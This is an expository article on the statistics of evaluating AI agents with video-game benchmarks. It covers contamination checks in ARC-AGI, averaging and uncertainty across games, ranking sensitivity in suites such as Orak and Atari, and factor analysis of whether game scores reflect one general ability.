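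This is convincing evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training. It doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles, or that its score would have been lower without the exposure. ARC publishes many example tasks, and a model could have learned the colour code from those.

ARC Prize goes further and describes how a developer could defeat a private test without ever seeing it:

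1. Ask a model to invent many new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. Have the model solve them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat this until the model has practised on millions of tasks.

By then, nearly every private task resembles something the model has practised, so it has little left to work out during the test. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with both earlier tests, deliberately or by accident. The colour code is consistent with that account, but also with the model having only read the public tasks.

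To guard against memorisation, ARC-AGI-3 uses 110 private games that share few mechanics with its 25 public ones. Half of the private games are semi-private, because ARC Prize has to send them to outside companies' models during official tests, which creates a small risk of leaks. Official scores are good evidence that a model hasn't memorised solutions, but an outsider can't tell from a score whether the developer trained it on thousands of similar games.

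### When are two games different?

ARC Prize requires each game in the benchmark to be unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. It checks this partly by comparing programs that solve the games. Suppose the program for game A has length *L*(A), the program for game B has length *L*(B), and a single program that solves both has length *L*(AB). The games are probably too similar if:

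*L*(AB) ≤ 0.5 × (*L*(A) + *L*(B))

ARC Prize would consider two games too similar if, for example, solving them separately took programs of 400 and 600 lines, but one program of 500 lines or fewer could solve both.

The idea is sensible, because games with shared rules can share code, but the threshold is lenient. A program that solves both games also solves the one that needs more code, so if every program is as short as possible, the joint program in this example needs at least 600 lines. The test would then catch only pairs that need practically the same program. Two games that need 500 lines each, with 400 in common, would pass, since the joint program needs 600 lines and the limit is 500. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so the test may catch more pairs, but passing it doesn't show that two games have little in common.

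### People bring knowledge too

Penalising a model for what it already knows may seem unfair, because people who start a new platform game have usually played others and expect spikes to hurt and coins to be worth collecting.

Whether prior knowledge is a problem depends on the claim. If the claim is that an agent can finish *Pokémon Red*, it doesn't matter whether the agent worked out the route or remembered it from a guide. But if the claim is that the agent can learn an unfamiliar game, a remembered route undermines it, because the agent already knew something about the game.

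ARC Prize tries to make the comparison fair by limiting what knowledge can help. Its games rely on things that nearly everyone understands, such as solid objects, simple geometry, gravity, and characters that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects, and each game's public name is a code, such as ls20, that doesn't reveal the goal. The human testers could still use what they had learned from other games, but they had never seen these.

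In TextQuests, a benchmark of old text adventures, the official hint booklets nearly doubled GPT-5's score. They would hardly have helped if the model had already known everything in them, so it can't have memorised the solutions completely, though it may have remembered parts of them.

### Change the game and test again

The most direct check for memorisation is to change the game and see how much the score drops. Different changes remove different kinds of help:

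| What the tester changes | What stops helping |
|---|---|
| Names, colours and wording | Remembered scripts and guides that refer to them |
| Maps, starting positions and the place of the goal | Remembered routes, fixed action sequences, and habits such as always running to the end |
| Rules | Remembered strategy, so the agent has to learn from play |

The agent should play both the original and the changed game with the same harness and run limits. People should also play both versions, because the changed game may simply be harder. These people should be new to the game, and each should play only one version so that nobody carries over what they learned. Comparing the agent with people who already know the original would instead test whether the agent depends on memory more than an experienced player does.

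The useful number is how much more the agent's score drops than people's:

extra drop = (agent on original − agent on changed) − (people on original − people on changed)

Suppose an agent wins 80% of its games on the original version and 40% on the changed one, while people win 75% and 65%. The agent's win rate drops by 40 percentage points and people's by 10. The extra 30-point drop would suggest that the agent relied on something specific to the original.

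The comparison needs many attempts. With 25 attempts in each of the four groups, the margin of error is about 35 points, so an extra drop of 30 points could be due to chance. With 100 in each group, the margin falls to about 18 points. The original score must also be high enough to leave room for a drop.

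## Averaging across games

A suite's average score depends on which games its makers chose, how they scaled each game's score and which kind of average they took. Anyone who uses that average to make a claim about games in general is also treating the suite as a sample of all games, although makers usually pick the games by hand.

### Three averages of the same ten scores

Suppose an agent gets these scores, in per cent, on ten games:

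0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 80, 100

- The mean is the total divided by ten: 300 / 10 = 30%.
- The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores: (15 + 20) / 2 = 17.5%.
- The interquartile mean is the mean of the middle half. A quarter of ten is 2.5, so rounding down drops two scores at each end: (5 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 30 + 40) / 6 = 20%.

The mean uses every game, but one huge score can dominate it if scores have no upper limit. The median describes a typical game but doesn't depend on the exact scores in most of the others. If this agent's four lowest scores all fell to zero, its median would still be 17.5%.

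The interquartile mean is a compromise between the mean and the median, but it discards the agent's worst failures, which matter a great deal if the claim is that the agent can handle any game. Testers can fix this by also reporting how many games the agent scored zero on.

### Uncertainty from runs and from games

If the testers ran the same agent on the same ten games again, its scores would change somewhat by luck. The scores also depend on which ten games the testers chose. This second source of uncertainty matters only for claims that go beyond those ten games, such as claims about general ability.

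Resampling gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the mean. A computer draws ten scores at random from the original ten, putting each one back before the next draw, and takes their mean. One set of draws might be 0, 5, 5, 15, 20, 20, 30, 80, 100 and 100, with a mean of 37.5%. The computer repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the means form the interval, which here runs from roughly 12% to 52%. With so few games, resampling makes the interval a little too narrow. The standard formula for small samples (a t-interval) gives 5% to 55%.

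Even if each of the ten scores were the average of a thousand runs, the cards and the interval would stay the same.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula behind this. Miller treats the questions in a language-model test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. With games in place of questions:

variance of the suite average = (*V*games + *V*runs / *K*) / *n*

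*V*games is the variance between the games' true average scores, *V*runs is the typical variance between repeat runs of one game, *K* is the number of runs per game, and *n* is the number of games. Only *V*runs is divided by *K*. Suppose the games' true averages have a standard deviation of 30 points and repeat runs have one of 20 points:

| Games | Runs per game | Total runs | Standard error from runs | Standard error from games | Combined |
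|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Fifty runs spread over fifty games give a much more precise estimate than a thousand runs of the same ten games. But one run per game doesn't show how reliable any single game's score is, so a suite that reports scores for individual games still needs several runs of each.

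Several tasks from one game provide less evidence than the same number of tasks from different games. GameWorld has 170 tasks from 34 games, and an agent that can't control a game will probably fail all five of its tasks. Miller recommends correcting the standard error for such groups. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

All of this assumes that the games were drawn at random. Zhang and colleagues instead chose theirs to represent popular genres, which is reasonable. Resampling a hand-picked suite shows how much the average depends on the particular games in it, but it can't add a genre that the designers left out. Resampling can also overstate the uncertainty. If designers always pick one game per genre, their next suite would resemble the first more than ten randomly drawn games would.

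### Leaving out one game at a time

A simpler check is to remove each game in turn and recompute the average. These figures are recalculated from the per-game scores that Zhang and colleagues published for VideoGameBench:

| Game left out | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48% | 0.09% |
| *Kirby's Dream Land* | 0% | 0.10% |
| *Pokémon Crystal* | 0.53% | 0% |
| Any other game | 0.53% | 0.10% |

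Without *Kirby's Dream Land*, Gemini's score is zero and GPT-4o leads the benchmark. Resampling the ten games with replacement would leave out *Kirby's Dream Land* about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and Gemini would score zero in those samples. The 95% interval for Gemini's score runs from 0% to 1.44%.

The choice of games also matters in much larger suites. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) uses published scores for eight learning agents on 57 Atari games and finds the overall ranking that disagrees least with the rankings on individual games. In 15 of the games, at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents are in the opposite order from the overall ranking. A suite weighted towards those 15 games could therefore produce a different ranking.

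Outside games, too, the choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) reranked more than 55 models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks from SuperGLUE, an eight-task language benchmark. Six different models came first, depending on the set. Dehghani and colleagues also object that averaging favours all-rounders, since one very low score can lower the ranking of a model that is excellent at the task a user cares about. That objection is fair when someone wants a model for a single job, but a very low score on one game should count against a claim of general capability.

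### How Atari comparisons went wrong

The best-known study of unreliable game averages is *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). It examined Atari 100k, a suite of 26 games in which reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, get the equivalent of two to three hours of practice per game. Researchers typically trained an agent three, five or ten times per game and reported the median across games without an uncertainty interval.

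Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods 100 times on every game. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to see what a laboratory with fewer runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that one method, DER, may have been better than another, OTR, even though DER's published median was lower. Reliable medians would have required about 50 to 100 runs per game, which was impractical for most laboratories.

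Some comparisons were also unfair. The paper introducing a method called CURL reported its best result from ten evaluations during training, while papers usually reported performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommended the interquartile mean, calculated from all runs pooled together, because it needs fewer runs than the median and extreme scores affect it less than they affect the mean. On the full Atari suite, two methods scored more than 5,000% of the human baseline on *James Bond*, which adds more than 90 percentage points to each method's mean over 55 games. The study also found that the methods ranked differently depending on the average used, so switching to the interquartile mean doesn't settle which method is best.

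The recommended intervals come from resampling runs within each game, so they estimate how much the result would vary if the same suite were run again. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, and the intervals became much wider.

#### Current practice

Many reinforcement learning researchers now follow this recommendation. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) describes the interquartile mean with a resampled interval as one of the field's most popular ways to report uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it for modified Atari games, after averaging scores across the versions of each game so that games with more versions don't count for more.

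Tanaka and Mahmood warn that researchers misread these intervals. An interval around an average shrinks as runs are added, even if the agent is as erratic as before. In one of their tests, a standard learning method failed to swing up a pendulum in about 30 of 100 runs. Someone who plans to train an agent only once needs to know about those failures, and a narrow interval around the average would not reveal them.

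Most suites for language models still use the plain mean, including VideoGameBench, TextQuests and ARC-AGI-3. Their scores can't go far above 100%, which avoids the *James Bond* problem, but the choice of games still makes the mean uncertain.

### Predicting 57 Atari games from five

Training an agent on all 57 standard Atari games takes a lot of computation, so Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, looked for a small set of games that would give nearly the same result. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms. For each possible set of five games, they fitted a formula that predicts an algorithm's median score over the whole suite from its five scores. They chose the set whose formula best predicted the medians of algorithms left out of the fitting.

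The winning games were *Battle Zone*, *Double Dunk*, *Name This Game*, *Phoenix* and *Q\*bert*. The median predicted from their scores is usually within about 10% of the true median. For DeepMind's MuZero, the prediction was 2,091% and the true median was 2,041%. *Name This Game* alone had a typical error of 27%, compared with 39% for seven games that an early DeepMind paper used, so the choice of games mattered more than their number.

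This is good evidence that many of the 57 Atari games give similar information about an algorithm, so researchers who only want the median can skip most of them. It is not evidence that the Atari suite is representative of other games. If a questionnaire has 57 versions of much the same question, five answers will predict the typical answer very well, regardless of what the questionnaire leaves out.

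Scores on the five games poorly predict scores on games where points are hard to find, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median is easy to predict partly because such games barely affect it. Aitchison and colleagues recommend testing agents on those games separately.

The formula also depends on the algorithms used to fit it. When Aitchison and colleagues applied it to four algorithms in a newer paper, the average error was 19% and two of the four swapped places in the ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found a similar weakness in small task sets for current agents. Sets chosen to reproduce earlier rankings had a rank correlation of 0.99 on one benchmark but as low as 0.48 on another. The paper attributes such drops to a change in the agents being ranked. Atari-5 is still in use, and Tanaka and Mahmood used its games to compare two older learning methods. The formula would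 need to be checked on language models before being used for them.

### Twelve games, three different leaders

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Orak*, tested 15 language models on 12 commercial games and published every game's score. Each score is a percentage of the maximum for the task, averaged over 3 to 20 attempts. The three models with the best average ranks, all since superseded, scored as follows:

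| Game | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Street Fighter III* | 13.3 | 19.5 | 29.7 |
| *Super Mario* | 38.0 | 31.6 | 34.1 |
| *Ace Attorney* | 55.7 | 59.1 | 85.3 |
| *Her Story* | 67.5 | 74.9 | 64.2 |
| *Pokémon Red* | 83.3 | 88.9 | 38.9 |
| *Darkest Dungeon* | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| *Minecraft* | 75.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| *Stardew Valley* | 59.2 | 92.3 | 81.4 |
| *StarCraft II* | 100.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 |
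| *Slay the Spire* | 51.9 | 26.2 | 23.6 |
| *Baba Is You* | 73.3 | 100.0 | 20.0 |
| *2048* | 5.1 | 10.2 | 5.6 |

Park and colleagues summarise the results by average rank, which is 3.5 for Gemini and 3.6 for both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The two GPT models tie even though GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by 80 points on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game, and trails it by 75 on *StarCraft II*. Ranks ignore the size of a lead, so a fraction of a point on *Darkest Dungeon* can count as much as a large lead on another game.

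The other summaries below are recalculated from the published scores. The interquartile mean uses the game averages instead of individual runs.

| Summary | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59.7 | 57.8 | 53.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Median | 63.4 | 66.1 | 51.6 | GPT-5 |
| Interquartile mean | 63.8 | 59.0 | 53.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Mean without *StarCraft II* | 56.0 | 60.8 | 49.7 | GPT-5 |
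| Mean without *Baba Is You* | 58.4 | 54.0 | 57.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Mean, each game divided by the novices' score | 96 | 84 | 94 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

GPT-5 ranks first, second or third depending on how the scores are summarized, and GPT-4o leads on three of the individual games if its tie on *StarCraft II* counts. The last row divides each score by the average of three human novices. They averaged 33.3% on *StarCraft II*, which suggests that one of them won. GPT-4o's 100% on that game therefore becomes 300%, which is enough to lift it above GPT-5.

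Scaling also determines how much each game counts, even in an unweighted mean. The *StarCraft II* score is a win rate, so it can range from 0 to 100. The three models' scores on *Darkest Dungeon* are within a point of each other, so that game barely affects their ranking.

When two agents play the same games, Miller recommends calculating the confidence interval from the difference between their scores on each game. GPT-5's mean is 3.9 points higher than GPT-4o's, but a t-interval over the 12 differences runs from 20 points in GPT-4o's favour to 28 in GPT-5's. These results give no good reason to expect either agent to do better on a new set of similar games.

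Some of the per-game results are also uncertain. The spread of GPT-5's score on *StarCraft II* is consistent with one win in four matches. Even if GPT-4o won all four of its matches, two equally good models would split the five wins this favourably to GPT-4o 7% of the time.

The harness may have helped GPT-4o as well, because Park and colleagues chose the default harness for each game based mainly on which one worked best with that model. On *StarCraft II*, GPT-4o scored 100% with the chosen harness but 0%, 50% and 50% with three others.

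### What to publish with an average

Readers can check a suite average if its makers publish four things:

- **Per-game results.** These should include the number of runs and the spread between them, so that anyone can try a different average or leave out a game.
- **The sampling rule.** The designers could, for example, list every Game Boy game that their emulator can run, sort the list by genre and draw three from each at random. If they picked the games by hand, they should say so and name the games they considered and rejected.
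- **An interval over games.** It should appear next to the interval over runs, with a label that says which is which. Comparisons between agents should use the differences on each game.
- **A sensitivity check.** This means recomputing the ranking without each game in turn, with a different average and with another reasonable scale, then reporting whether the leader changes.

With ten or twelve games, the interval over games will often be too wide to separate the leading agents. Testers can add games or limit their claim to the games they tested. For example, "Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest mean on these twelve games" is accurate, and to support it testers need to report only the uncertainty from repeat runs.

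## Do scores on different games reflect one general ability?

A single average over many games makes most sense if the games measure something in common. For language models, they seem to. Across 13 models in *LMGAME-BENCH*, those that did well in one game usually did well in the others. But model size, a shared harness and other factors can also make scores rise and fall together, and the published game studies include too few models to separate these factors from a general ability.

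### Convergent and discriminant evidence

A game used to test an ability, like the anxiety test that Cronbach and Meehl described, needs convergent evidence (its scores agree with tests of the same ability) and discriminant evidence (its scores agree less with tests of other abilities).

Suppose a tester claims that two games both measure planning, and their scores correlate at 0.8 across a group of agents. That correlation alone is weak evidence for the claim. If each game also correlates at 0.8 with a quiz about film stars, the games share whatever makes an agent good at quizzes, and there is no reason to single out planning. If each game's correlation with the quiz is only 0.2, the tester's claim is much better supported.

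Scores on different games can also agree because of how the games are tested. If an agent can't read the screen format that a harness uses for two games, it will do badly in both, however well it plans. A careful tester therefore measures each ability in several formats and checks whether scores for the same ability in different formats agree more than scores for different abilities in the same format.

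### Factor analysis and item response theory

GVGAI-LLM, the suite of simple arcade games by Li and colleagues, provides a table small enough to show how the statistics work. These are win rates for nine language models, all now superseded, and five other programs:

| Agent | *Aliens* | *Escape* | *Sokoban* | *Zelda* | *Boulderdash* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
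| o3-mini | 80% | 44% | 52% | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 36% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 96% | 68% | 76% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0% | 24% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28% | 60% | 56% | 64% | 0% |
| olets (search) | 100% | 68% | 24% | 76% | 56% |
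| sampleMCTS (search) | 100% | 0% | 40% | 24% | 28% |
| sampleRHEA (search) | 100% | 24% | 24% | 36% | 4% |
| DQN (trained by trial and error) | 56% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO (trained by trial and error) | 64% | 12% | 12% | 8% | 0% |

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between the columns and looks for a few underlying variables, called factors, that would reproduce them. With one factor, the model for agent *i* and game *j* is:

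score of *i* in *j* = λ_j × F_i + (a part specific to that game)

F_i is the agent's position on the factor, and the loading λ_j is how closely the game's scores follow that factor. If scores are standardised, the model predicts that the correlation between two games is the product of their loadings, so games with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies the method to language models and notes that the analogy with people taking a test is mathematical, not cognitive.

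The results below are recalculated from the published win rates. Among the nine language models, scores on any two of the first four games correlate at between 0.80 and 0.93. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. This sum, called the first component, captures 90% of the variation here, so a single number describes the nine models' results in these games quite well.

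Including the five other programs lowers the share to 75% and the correlation between *Aliens* and *Escape* from 0.80 to 0.40. One of the search programs, sampleMCTS, won every attempt at *Aliens* and none at *Escape*. The games are the same in both calculations, so the strength of a common factor depends on which agents are in the sample.

*Boulderdash* adds nothing to the analysis of the language models because they all scored zero, and scores that don't vary can't be correlated with scores on other games.

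Item response theory describes each game separately. In its two-parameter version, the chance that an agent succeeds is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The agent has an ability *θ*. The game has a difficulty *b*, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the game separates stronger agents from weaker ones. Here are three invented games with the same difficulty, *b* = 1:

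| Discrimination | Agent with ability 0 | Agent with ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| −0.5 | 62% | 38% |

A win in the first game is strong evidence of ability, while a win in the second is weak evidence. In the third, weaker agents do better, which usually means the game or its scoring is flawed. Jo and Wilson point out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates if they answered different questions correctly.

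A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from the table of results. This version of the model assumes there is only one ability, so a good estimate of *θ* is not evidence that one ability is enough to explain the results.

### Do "reasoning" tests measure something different from "knowledge" tests?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for convergent and discriminant evidence on an unusually large scale. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the 17 capability benchmarks under four labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and the 39 safety benchmarks under seven. They dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four whose answer format distorted the scores, which left 48.

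They calculated the rank correlation across the models for every pair of benchmarks, then compared pairs that share a label with pairs that don't. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were distinct abilities, scores on reasoning tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on knowledge tests.

Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks with different labels correlated about as strongly as those with the same label, except for summarisation. The result held when they split the models into those released before and after October 2024.

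They also used item response theory on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Separate abilities improved the score by an average of 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge one, so they helped no more when the benchmarks were labelled as testing different things.

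The method can detect a difference when there is one. Models that do well on benchmarks that test whether they refuse harmful requests tend to do badly on benchmarks that test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. For these pairs of benchmarks, predicting scores with separate abilities instead of a single one improved the prediction by 0.062.

A benchmark's format sometimes mattered more than its label. Desai and colleagues sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers checked for an exact match, and free answers graded by another model. They then used both format and label to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. The effects of format and label are hard to separate, though, because nearly all the refusal benchmarks are graded by a model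 and the reasoning benchmarks aren't. Stronger evidence comes from the one refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions, which grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than the other refusal tests.

These results may mean that the capability benchmarks all measure one broad ability, or that the labels are too loose to distinguish the separate abilities that exist. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't account for a dominant general dimension, which could hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge. They suggest removing the first principal component before comparing the labels.

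The study didn't test games directly. To save computing time, it excluded every task that takes more than one turn, as nearly all games do. Its results are still a reason for caution about game suites whose makers label one game "planning" and another "spatial reasoning". Without discriminant evidence, nobody knows whether the two games measure different abilities or the same one.

### Atari and general video game playing

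Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks*, applied item response theory to two collections of game results. The Atari collection covered about 40 learning methods from about a dozen papers, and a method succeeded at a game if it at least matched the human score. The second collection covered 23 programs from the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, and a program succeeded at a level if it won more often than it lost. Games and levels that all entrants passed or all entrants failed can't be used to estimate the model's parameters. Removing them left 41 Atari games and 154 competition levels.

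Discrimination was positive in 37 of the 41 Atari games and 148 of the 154 levels, meaning that methods with more overall ability were more likely to succeed in them. A common ability would produce this result, but the test is easy to pass. Each game contributes to the overall ability it is compared with, and even a discrimination barely above zero counts as positive. Two competition levels had values of 0.04, so winning them is almost no evidence of overall ability.

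The exceptions can reveal faults in the games. *Tennis* had the highest difficulty of the Atari games but a negative discrimination, meaning weaker methods were slightly more likely to succeed. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest this is because a player can avoid a very bad score by never serving.

They also measured generality, by which they mean how consistently an agent handles games of similar difficulty. They sorted the games into difficulty groups and calculated the variance of the agent's scores within each:

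generality = 1 / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … )

Two agents that each win four of eight games can differ in generality. If agent A wins all four easy games and loses all four hard ones, the variance within each group is zero and its generality is infinite. If agent B wins two easy games and two hard ones, the variance is 0.25 in each group and its generality is 1 / 0.5 = 2. Difficulty doesn't explain which games B wins, perhaps because it specialises in one type of game.

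Ability and generality were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for the competition. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo find this reassuring because it suggests that the better methods had not improved by specialising. But with so few methods, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as about −0.45 in both cases.

An agent that wins only the easiest games and loses all the others gets a perfect generality value, so generality in this sense doesn't mean broad capability. The Atari methods also trained a separate player for each game.

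### How scores on five well-known games agree

LMGAME-BENCH is more relevant to current agents, because each language model in it plays every game without being retrained. It has published scores for 13 models from 2024 and 2025, using a harness that helps them read the screen and remember earlier moves. These are rank correlations recalculated from those scores, without *Super Mario Bros.*, which is too noisy and has no results for some of the models:

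| | *Tetris* | *2048* | *Candy Crush* | *Ace Attorney* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sokoban* | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| *Tetris* | | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| *2048* | | | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| *Candy Crush* | | | | 0.54 |

All ten correlations are positive and average 0.65, and the first component accounts for about 73% of the variation in the ranks. *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom story that is mostly reading, correlates at 0.79 with *Tetris*, and a skill specific to falling blocks would not easily explain that.

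Despite the common factor, a model's rank can differ widely between games. o1 had the best score in *2048* but ranked ninth of 13 in *Candy Crush*. Among the five models with the highest averages on LMGame Bench's *Leaderboard* in December 2025, GPT-5 was first in *Sokoban*, Grok 4 in *Tetris*, o1 in *2048* and o3 in *Candy Crush*.

In the same paper, the researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simplified *Sokoban* and tested it on other games. Its score on a simplified *Tetris* with one type of block rose from 9.0 to 17.6, but with two types of block it rose only from 4.7 to 5.1. Training on *Tetris* raised its score on the small *Sokoban* board from 11.3 to 13.3. The two games seem to share something a model can learn, but most of what the model learned from *Tetris* did not transfer to *Sokoban*.

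#### Correlations with other benchmarks

The paper also compares the games with 20 non-game benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, coding and language. It reports that *Sokoban* correlates strongly with mathematics and coding, *Candy Crush* with coding, and *Ace Attorney* with a language test. It concludes that each game requires its own mix of abilities.

These correlations use only eight models. Five games and 20 benchmarks make 100 pairs, so if none were related, about five would still look significant at the usual 5% level. Many pairs probably are related, but with so few models it's hard to say which.

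The researchers also tried to predict each game's ranking from a weighted combination of five types of benchmark. With a constant term, this formula has six adjustable numbers and only eight models to fit. Ordinary regression on five meaningless predictors would, on average, explain 5/7 of the variation in eight results, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.85. The researchers didn't allow negative weights, which makes a close fit by chance less likely, but their correlation of 0.93 for *Sokoban* is still much less impressive than it looks.

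The weights also change with the choice of predictors. In one version of the formula for *Tetris*, coding (2.2) and mathematics (2.0) had the largest weights. In another, where tests of knowledge and puzzle-solving replaced those of language and physics, puzzle-solving had a weight of 6.6, coding 0.5 and mathematics almost zero. The claim that mathematics and coding drive *Tetris* rankings therefore depends on which other tests are in the formula.

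### How many models does a factor need?

This table shows how much a measured correlation of 0.65 can tell us with different numbers of models. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals and assume that the models are independent of each other:

| Models | Plausible true correlation |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| 13 | 0.15 to 0.88 |
| 53 | 0.46 to 0.78 |
| 156 | 0.55 to 0.73 |

A correlation of 0.65 between 13 models' scores on two games is good evidence that the games have something in common, but the overlap could be anywhere from very small to nearly complete. With only eight models, the same correlation could occur even if the games had nothing in common.

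Models in the same family, such as the versions of Gemini, share much of their design and training, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their intervals.

The largest studies of this kind don't involve games. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. It treats 100 models as the minimum for a valid factor analysis. By that standard, no game study here includes enough models to show how many factors there are.

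### The evidence from people

The best case for using game suites to measure general ability comes from psychology. In *Can we reliably measure the general factor of intelligence (g)*, Quiroga, Escorial and colleagues (2015) had 188 undergraduates play 12 video games and take 11 intelligence tests. They extracted a general factor from each set of scores, and the two factors correlated at 0.93.

The 2015 games were mostly "brain games", which resemble intelligence tests, so the high correlation may not be surprising. In 2019, Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues, in *Intelligence and video games*, repeated the study with ten games from several genres, including shooters, sports and platform games. The participants, 134 undergraduates (105 of them women), also took six tests of reasoning, spatial ability and speed. This time the two general factors correlated at 0.79.

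Single games were much weaker measures, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.60 with a test of abstract reasoning. The correlation of 0.79 is higher because it is between factors, which leave out most of the luck and the skills specific to each game. This is a good reason to use a suite instead of a single game.

The 2019 result depends on how the researchers chose the games and analyzed the scores. They reviewed more than 30 games and excluded those that relied heavily on memory or vocabulary. They preferred moderately complex games in which practice on one level doesn't make the next one automatic. A one-factor model didn't fit the game scores well until they allowed extra correlations within two pairs of similar games. Two games were too hard, so the researchers switched to other levels partway through the study and rescaled the scores.

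Other studies have found weaker correlations. *Intelligence and video games* cites a correlation of 0.44 between a reasoning test and skill at two competitive online games, and correlations from 0.17 to 0.65 for a set of 20 casual games. The high figures therefore apply to well-chosen games under laboratory conditions.

#### Why AI models may be different

More than 90% of participants in the 2019 study were unfamiliar with the games, so their scores reflected how quickly they could learn. Language models' training data may include guides to *Tetris* and *Sokoban*, and developers can also train a model on one type of game. People can practise too, but the studies tested them before they had much chance to.

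The human correlations also describe differences among people, who have much in common, such as eyes, hands and a memory that lasts from one move to the next. AI agents can lack any of these or have far more of them. That is why sampleMCTS, which plans by simulating moves, could win every attempt at *Aliens* and none at *Escape*.

Even if game scores correlated as strongly across AI models as they do across undergraduates, the cause could be different, because undergraduates aren't designed to score well on games. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that developers build each model to improve on earlier ones and often aim at known benchmarks.

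### What else could produce a common factor?

The common factor in game scores may well be a broad ability, but several other causes could produce the same correlations. These explanations lead to different predictions about new games.

The release date is the simplest. Krakauer found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks, none of them games. Part of this is because early models were bad at everything and later ones were good at everything. Suppose scores on two games each correlate at 0.8 with release date. They would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even if they had nothing else in common. If the measured correlation is 0.70, the correlation that remains after adjusting for date is:

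(0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.17

Krakauer also compared models from the same period. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. The drop could mean that newer models are more specialised, but four models are far too few to establish that, because their scores can have at most three components, and the first must explain at least a third of the variation.

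Model size could have a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an earlier factor analysis in which the largest factor, labelled "Comprehension", correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). An apparent ability may therefore partly reflect model size.

Adjusting for size or date can remove too much, however. If larger models score higher because they are more capable, subtracting the effect of size also removes the ability the tester wants to measure. Knowing that the differences between models come from size doesn't tell the tester whether they carry over to new tasks. Comparing models of similar size and age would show whether the games share anything beyond general progress.

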